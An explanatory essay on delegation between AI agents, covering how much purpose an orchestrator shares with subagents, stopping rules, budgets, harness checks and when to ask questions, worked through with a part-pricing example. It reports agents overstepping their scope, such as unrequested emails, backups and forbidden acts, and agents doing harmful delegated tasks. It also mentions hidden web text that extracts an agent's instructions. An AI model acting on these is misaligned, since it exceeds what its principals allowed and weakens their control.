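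Confidentiality is a better argument for withholding the purpose, because a subagent can't reveal what it doesn't know. The subagent pricing the part may write to suppliers, and it could mention the bid in its first message. Hidden text on a web page can also trick an agent into revealing its instructions. The orchestrator can instead pass on just the requirements that follow from the purpose, such as a written quotation that is valid until the end of June, from any supplier except one that it names. This works as long as the orchestrator has thought of everything, but if a supplier offers a slightly different part at half the price, the subagent can't tell whether the firm could use it.

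Secrecy can also prevent an agent from noticing that a task is harmful. In *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), four of six models carried out harmful tasks more often when a subordinate saw only the part delegated to it. The delegating agents were also under pressure to perform, which may account for some of the increase.

Knowing the purpose can bias a result. A subagent told that the firm hopes to pay less than 100 euros may search until it finds such a price and then stop. This risk is a good reason not to tell a reviewer which answer is hoped for. But in the affordability check, the subagent needs the 100-euro limit to know that it can stop after a quote or two. The orchestrator can reduce the bias by giving the limit and asking for typical prices, so that one unusually cheap listing doesn't end the search.

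An agent may also treat the purpose as permission to do more than its task. If it knows the bid closes on Friday, it may try to negotiate a discount or reserve the part. Either could help the bid, but the orchestrator asked for neither and may have good reasons to wait. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email that nobody requested or makes precautionary backups of code. The tests Kutasov and colleagues used are an extreme case, since the forbidden act served the goal the model had been pursuing.

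Withholding the purpose doesn't remove this risk. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, agents overstepped on simple requests that had no grand purpose. In Li and colleagues' comparison, models reinterpreted rules to justify harm most often when the rules came without reasons. However, the reasons supplied in that comparison explained why the model should respect a limit, which a sentence about winning a bid doesn't do.

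A brief can therefore state both the purpose and the scope: "The price is for a bid that closes on Friday. Collect quotations, but do not negotiate, reserve or order anything." The first sentence helps the subagent judge how many quotations to collect, and the second rules out other ways of helping the bid. Since written limits made little difference in the set of 500 scenarios, the orchestrator should not rely on the second sentence where a mistake would be hard to undo. In Ruan and colleagues' system, the orchestrator also chooses each subagent's tools, so it can explain the bid fully but withhold the tool for placing orders.

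## Stopping rules, budgets and questions to the parent

An orchestrator that leaves out the purpose has other ways to get a subagent to stop at the right point. It can write a stopping rule into the brief, have the harness check a condition, use a model trained to stop, or let the subagent ask questions. These methods pass on only part of the purpose, and they fail when the right stopping point depends on the rest.

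### Rules in the prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) includes a sample prompt for developers who find that the model gathers too much context before it acts. The prompt lists two signs that it is time to stop searching: the model can name the exact content it has to change, and about 70 percent of its top search results point to the same place. If the signs conflict, the model may run one more batch of searches, and then it has to proceed.

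The developer writes these criteria, and the model decides when it has met them. They suit a change to a program, because an agent that knows which lines to change gains little from reading more. When the task is to find a price, agreement between results is a weaker sign that the agent can stop. Ten catalogue listings may agree because the sellers all copied the manufacturer's list price, and the firm could still pay a quite different price. That agreement is good enough for a rough plan but not for a bid, yet the 70 percent criterion is the same for both.

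A stricter prompt in the guide sets a budget of two tool calls and allows an answer that may not be fully correct. Another instructs the model to keep going until it is sure it has solved the problem. The right choice depends on what the answer is for, as with the thoroughness levels in Claude Code, and someone has to make it before the search begins. An agent learns even less about the purpose from a budget than from the early-stop criteria, since a budget shows only how much effort the orchestrator is willing to spend.

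Rules can also stop working when the model changes. The developers of Cursor, a code editor, had told earlier models to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. GPT-5 already gathered context readily, and on small tasks the same prompt made it search repeatedly even when it knew enough. The developers softened the wording, and OpenAI reports that the model then made better decisions about when to search.

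OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, for a later model, relies less on procedures. It advises developers to describe the outcome they want and to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. After each result, the model should check whether it can answer the core request with useful evidence, and answer if it can. It should search again if a required fact is missing or the user asked for exhaustive coverage, but not to improve the phrasing or add examples.

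The advice against searching for better phrasing applies to almost any purpose, but the test about the core request is only as good as the request. If the request is just "find the market price of this part", one catalogue listing answers it, and a subagent working on a bid would stop far too soon. One listing would not be enough if the request also said that the price will bind the firm. Neither guide gives measurements to support its advice on stopping.

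### Wording that adds work

Phrases that nobody meant as stopping rules can also change how long an agent works. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested this on 24 small programming tasks with six open models and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a function returns the discount instead of the discounted price. The standard prompt named the file to change and the tests that had to pass, and ended with "Stop when the tests pass." The researchers then added one passage at a time.

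One passage asked the agent to come up with several approaches and compare their trade-offs before choosing the best. It multiplied the open models' reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. The agents typically worked out about three extra solutions and discarded them. They solved 95.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 96.5 percent under the standard prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. A passage that only restated the task had almost no effect, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the extra reasoning.

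Another passage, which demanded certainty "beyond any doubt", multiplied reasoning by only 1.3 to 1.9, but the agents also made about two more tool calls after the tests had passed. In the most extreme run, an agent repeated a set of passing tests six times. The prompt still told the agents to stop when the tests passed, but the demand for certainty gave them a different stopping condition that no test can satisfy. Weinberger and Hozez suggest replacing such demands with a concrete rule to run the relevant tests after the last edit, and again only after a change or a failure.

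Either passage could be reasonable for a different purpose. A developer choosing the structure of a new program wants to compare designs, but the benchmark contained hardly any such tasks. An orchestrator that adds "consider several approaches" to every brief asks its subagents for a comparison that most parent tasks don't need.

The researchers also tried to save effort with a template that told the agent to start with the failing test and the likeliest files, read others only when the evidence required it, make the smallest sufficient change, and stop as soon as the acceptance criteria passed. The template did not raise costs, but it shortened the reasoning of only one model, perhaps because the standard prompt already set a scope and a stopping rule.

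The template made agents perform worse on a task with an ambiguous specification. A file in the repository contained the missing requirements, but agents with the template looked for less evidence and overlooked it. They failed hidden tests in three of five runs, while agents with the standard prompt failed in none of five. Ten runs are very few, but the failure is easy to explain. An agent can meet acceptance criteria that omit a requirement before the work is finished, and if it stops then, it never discovers what was missing. Weinberger and Hozez therefore advise telling the agent to inspect the repository whenever the specification is unclear.

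The harness made a bigger difference than any of these phrases. With the same model, task and prompt, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as a simpler harness called PI.DEV. About half of the tool calls in Claude Code were test runs, compared with 22 percent in PI.DEV. A budget that an orchestrator sets from experience with one harness may be far too small or too large in another.

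### Conditions that software checks

A harness can check whether the work is finished instead of leaving that to the working agent. Huawei's *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an open-source harness with a Goal Mode, which keeps the goal of a task on record across several attempts. An evaluator looks at the progress and returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked". Developers can use the working agent's own assessment, a separate evaluator, or both. The work ends as soon as

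the evaluator returns "complete" or "blocked", or the task reaches a hard limit

The limits cover things like the number of attempts, time and resources, and they matter most when the check can never pass. Suppose the goal is to obtain three written quotations, but only two companies sell the part. The evaluator should return "blocked", but a poor one will keep returning "continue" until the task reaches a limit.

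The harness records a limit separately from the evaluator's result, so the orchestrator can see whether the subagent finished, got stuck or ran out of time. The orchestrator still needs to know the task's purpose to decide what to do next. Two quotations are plenty for a rough plan, but for a bid it may have to look for another part. The team tested the whole harness on programming benchmarks, where it scored well, but did not test Goal Mode separately, so the results don't show how much Goal Mode helped.

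*ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar idea to phone tasks. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, splits a request, such as recording an expense, into subgoals. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, carries them out by choosing taps and text entries from a list. It works under what Zhang calls a delegation contract, which sets for each subgoal an objective, any text to enter, and a completion condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed".

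The cheaper model outputs DONE when it judges the condition met, or BREAK when it can't continue. Before accepting DONE, the software runs its own checks, such as whether the model has entered the required values. The software interrupts the subgoal if the condition still isn't met after 12 actions, or sooner if the same screen keeps coming back.

An interruption or a BREAK returns control to the large model, which can revise the subgoal or change the rest of the plan. Zhang calls this Rescue. The full system completed 96.3 percent of tasks on AndroidWorld, a public benchmark of phone tasks. When the first interruption ended the task instead, the completion rate fell to 60.3 percent. Most of the benefit of the limit therefore comes from returning control to an agent that knows the whole request.

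The cheaper model triggered 296 of the 414 rescues itself, and the software triggered the rest. An open model used in its place, Qwen3.5-9B, almost never signalled BREAK. On tasks that both versions solved, it averaged 18.6 actions instead of 12.7. An orchestrator can't rely on a subagent like that to signal for help, so the limit matters more.

A task may be unfinished even when every subgoal has met its condition, so the large model checks the final state of the phone against the original request. Without this review, success fell to 74.4 percent. Some of the drop comes from tasks that ask a question, because the large model gives the final answer during the review. Zhang therefore looked separately at 254 runs of tasks that did not ask a question, in which the version without review had completed all its subgoals. The full system solved 56 of these that the version without review failed,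 and the reverse happened once.

These failures show why a checked condition is a proxy. It covers what software or a cheap model can observe when the subgoal ends, and the parent task usually needs more than that. A phone can display a saved expense with the wrong date. Three written quotations can all come from resellers of the same stock, and all can leave out delivery. A more detailed condition closes some of these gaps, but somebody has to think of them beforehand. An agent that tries hard enough to pass the check may also make the result worse, as best-of-n selection did with reward scores.

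The large model catches many of these gaps because it has the original request, which gives the purpose of the subgoals. An orchestrator can do the same when a subagent is looking for a price. It can give the subagent a simple stopping condition, keep the purpose to itself and check the result against it at the end. This catches undershoot, since the orchestrator can send the subagent back for more quotations, but it can't prevent overshoot, because the subagent has already done the extra work by then.

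### Training an agent to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise when it has enough information for a medical diagnosis. A simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, the small model Qwen2.5-3B decides whether to stop the questioning. When the questioning stops, a separate model makes a diagnosis from the conversation.

The training data consisted of pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last question and answer sharply raise the chance of a correct diagnosis. In the other, a different last question leaves that chance below 30 percent. The researchers labelled the first "terminate" and the second "continue", and added a written explanation to each. Both conversations have the same number of questions, so a model can't learn the right label from the length.

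That matters because models easily learn to stop based on how long they have been working, as the agents with the broken search tool did. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary examples, it became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. After training on the pairs, it became more likely to stop when the decisive answer arrived. Training on the pairs also led to more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions in every case, with the average number kept the same. The advantage shrank on skin diseases, which were unlike the training cases, but the model trained on ordinary examples did worse there than asking a fixed number of questions. On competition mathematics, the method gave more correct answers with less reasoning.

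Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, trained agents that answer questions with a search tool. During training, their system scored each search by

utility = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Novelty measures how much the results add to what the agent already has, effectiveness measures how much they help answer the question, and ρ sets the balance between the two. After several low-scoring searches, the system sent the agent a message to stop. If the agent tried to stop while its searches still scored high and it wasn't yet confident in the correct answer, the system sent a message to search once more. The researchers gradually removed these messages, so the finished agent worked without them.

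On seven sets of questions, Xiong and colleagues' larger agent gave the exact answer 9.4 percentage points more often than one version of Search-R1, the trained search agent that often kept using a broken tool, and about 5 points more often than the best version. Their system also taught agents how much of each article to read, so better stopping accounts for only part of the gain. When they trained their smaller agent without the messages about stopping and continuing, its score fell by about 3 points.

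A trained stopping point reflects the goals of whoever designed the training. In the medical study, the labels depend on how often one particular model, Llama-3.1-8B, reaches the right diagnosis. A better diagnostician might need fewer questions. The labels also don't take into account what the diagnosis is for. In a version with extra reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for stopping once the diagnosis had at least a 50 percent chance of being right. That might be enough to choose which specialist the patient should see, but not to start chemotherapy. Xiong and colleagues rewarded answers that matched a reference answer and treated all wrong answers as equally bad.

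Agents trained in this way learn an aspiration level that suits the training tasks, and they may apply it to all other tasks. They could become very good at noticing when another quote would add little to the estimate, yet still gather as many quotes for a plan as for a bid. The pairs of conversations suggest a remedy that neither study tried. Developers could show a model the same evidence with two different purposes, and label one case "terminate" and the other "continue".

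### What an answer is worth

A subagent that doesn't know the purpose can ask for it. In the price example, not knowing whether the price was for a plan or a bid added 6.4 euros to the average cost. If the two purposes are equally likely, the subagent should ask whenever the question costs less than 6.4 euros, counting the delay and the orchestrator's effort. The answer is worth less if one purpose is much more common than the other.

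The answer's value also falls as the work goes on. Even a plan needs two quotes, so the subagent can ask at the start and gather those two while it waits. The answer is still worth 6.4 euros once it has them. After 14 quotes, the answer saves nothing if the price was for a plan. If it was for a bid, gathering six more quotes would save 2.6 euros. On average, the answer is then worth only 1.3 euros.

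The subagent may also be able to find the purpose in the project's files. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, built a model of this choice between searching and asking. Let p be the chance that the files contain the missing information, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p·α·(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p·(1 − α)ᵏ)

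Each failed search makes it more likely that the information isn't there. Suppose the chance that it is there, p, is 0.6, and the chance that a search finds it if it is there, α, is 0.5. Then the chance of success is 30 percent for the first search, 21 percent for the second if the first fails, and 14 percent for the third if both fail.

Suppose a search costs 1 euro and a question costs 6. A search is worth making if its chance of success is above one in six, or about 17 percent, because a successful search saves the cost of the question. The subagent should search twice and then ask. If a question cost 10 euros, the subagent should still search twice, but then gather 14 quotes without asking, because not knowing the purpose costs only 6.4 euros, less than the question.

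Wang and colleagues' model also includes the cost of delay and assumes that the agent can't finish without the information. They prove that the best policy for an agent with nothing else to do again depends on the number of failed searches, with two thresholds determining whether it should search again or ask. An agent with other work may do better to ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

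When several agents depend on one busy person, a question from one of them delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each agent separately is always best. They propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three simpler rules. The model assumes that p and α are known and that every answer is correct, but a hurried manager may answer wrongly.

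An orchestrator that sends a bare instruction to 50 subagents could create such a queue. If every subagent asked about the purpose at 6 euros a question, the answers would cost 300 euros, while stating the purpose in the briefs would have cost almost nothing. Questions make more sense for things the orchestrator could not have foreseen, such as whether the firm would accept a used part.

How readily an agent should ask also depends on what it is about to do. OpenAI recommends that a shopping agent ask about even slight uncertainty before it pays, but almost never before it searches. An unwanted purchase may be hard to reverse, while an unnecessary search takes only a moment. An agent can follow this rule without knowing the purpose of its task because the rule depends on the action, but for the same reason the rule can't help a subagent decide how many searches to make.

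### Asking for more time or a stronger agent

A subagent can also ask for a bigger budget. Under OpenAI's prompt with the limit of two tool calls, a model that needs more time must report its findings and open questions, and continue only if the user agrees. A subagent could return two quotes and ask whether to collect more. The orchestrator can then decide knowing both the purpose and the first results. It had to set the original budget before anyone knew the price. If the subagent can report only once, it can put the request in its final message, and the orchestrator can pass the findings to a new subagent.

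Sometimes the agent needs a more capable colleague rather than more time. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a weaker model should hand its task to a stronger one. Let b be the weaker model's chance of getting the answer right, r the stronger model's chance, γ the cost of handing over, and L the cost of a wrong answer. At the last step, the weaker model should hand over if

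b < r − γ/L

Suppose the stronger model is right 90 percent of the time and handing over costs 2 euros. If a wrong answer costs 4 euros, the weaker model should hand over only when its own chance of being right is below 40 percent, so at 60 percent it should finish the job itself. If a wrong answer costs 100 euros, the threshold rises to 88 percent, and the same model should hand over. The weaker model can learn the cost of a wrong answer only from the purpose of the task or from someone who knows it.

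Earlier in the work, handing over saves the effort of the remaining steps, but another step might show that the weaker model is on the right track. Shaikh proves that if each step gives independent evidence about whether the model will succeed, the best policy is still a threshold on b, though the threshold changes from step to step.

A model that is confidently wrong will overestimate b and keep the task. Shaikh's main conclusion is that improving this estimate matters more than refining the rule. In a first test, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. Letting it hand over partway through gave better results for the same cost than judging its finished answers. The test confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions, but it used one fixed threshold, so it didn't try out the full policy.

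### Four briefs for one price

Suppose the firm needs twenty of the part and can afford 100 euros for each. Each quote costs 1 euro to collect and is typically 20 euros too high or too low. Four subagents look for the price, each with a different brief:

- Bare instruction: "Find the market price of this part."
- Budget: "Find the market price of this part. Collect up to 10 quotes."
- End condition: "Find the market price of this part. Stop when the typical error of your average is 5 euros or less."
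- Purpose: "Find the market price of this part. We need twenty and will drop the design if they cost more than 100 euros each."

The first two quotes are 145 and 175 euros, an average of 160.

The subagent that received only the instruction can't tell that 160 euros is too much. If it assumes that plans and bids are equally likely, it will collect 14 quotes. Another model might stop after two or look for forty, and the orchestrator couldn't fault it based on the brief.

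A budget keeps the subagent from spending more than 10 euros, but gives it no new reason to stop after two quotes. It will probably collect all ten, as the small models with a broken search tool kept going until they had used their last action.

The end condition is the easiest to check, but here it takes the most work to meet. The subagent needs 16 quotes, and it then returns a precise estimate of a price the firm can't pay.

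The subagent that knows the purpose can stop at once, as in the earlier affordability check. It reports that the part is too expensive and includes both quotes.

The other three would do the same amount of work if the price were close to the limit. If the first four quotes average 110 euros, for example, the subagent that knows the purpose should collect at least four more, as calculated earlier.

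| Brief | Who decides when to stop | Quotes if the first two average 160 euros | Quotes if the first four average 110 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | The subagent, by guessing | about 14 | about 14 |
| Budget | The subagent, up to the limit | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| End condition | The subagent or the harness | 16 | 16 |
| Purpose | The subagent | 2 | at least 8 |

In both cases, a better end condition would work as well as the purpose. The orchestrator could write, "Stop when the price is clearly above or clearly below 100 euros." But suppose a supplier offers a price of 95 euros for orders of twenty or more. A subagent with only this condition doesn't know how many parts the firm needs, so it may ignore the offer and report that the price is clearly above 100. A subagent that knows the purpose has a reason to ask for the offer in writing.

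The table assumes that all four subagents act sensibly on what they know. In practice, the one that knows the purpose might keep looking for a low price. The orchestrator can guard against this by having the harness stop the subagent at ten quotes and asking the subagent to report if the answer is still unclear. If ten quotes average 104 euros, the subagent returns that figure and says it can't tell whether the part is affordable. The orchestrator, which knows how dropping the design would affect the rest of the project, can then decide whether to get more quotes.
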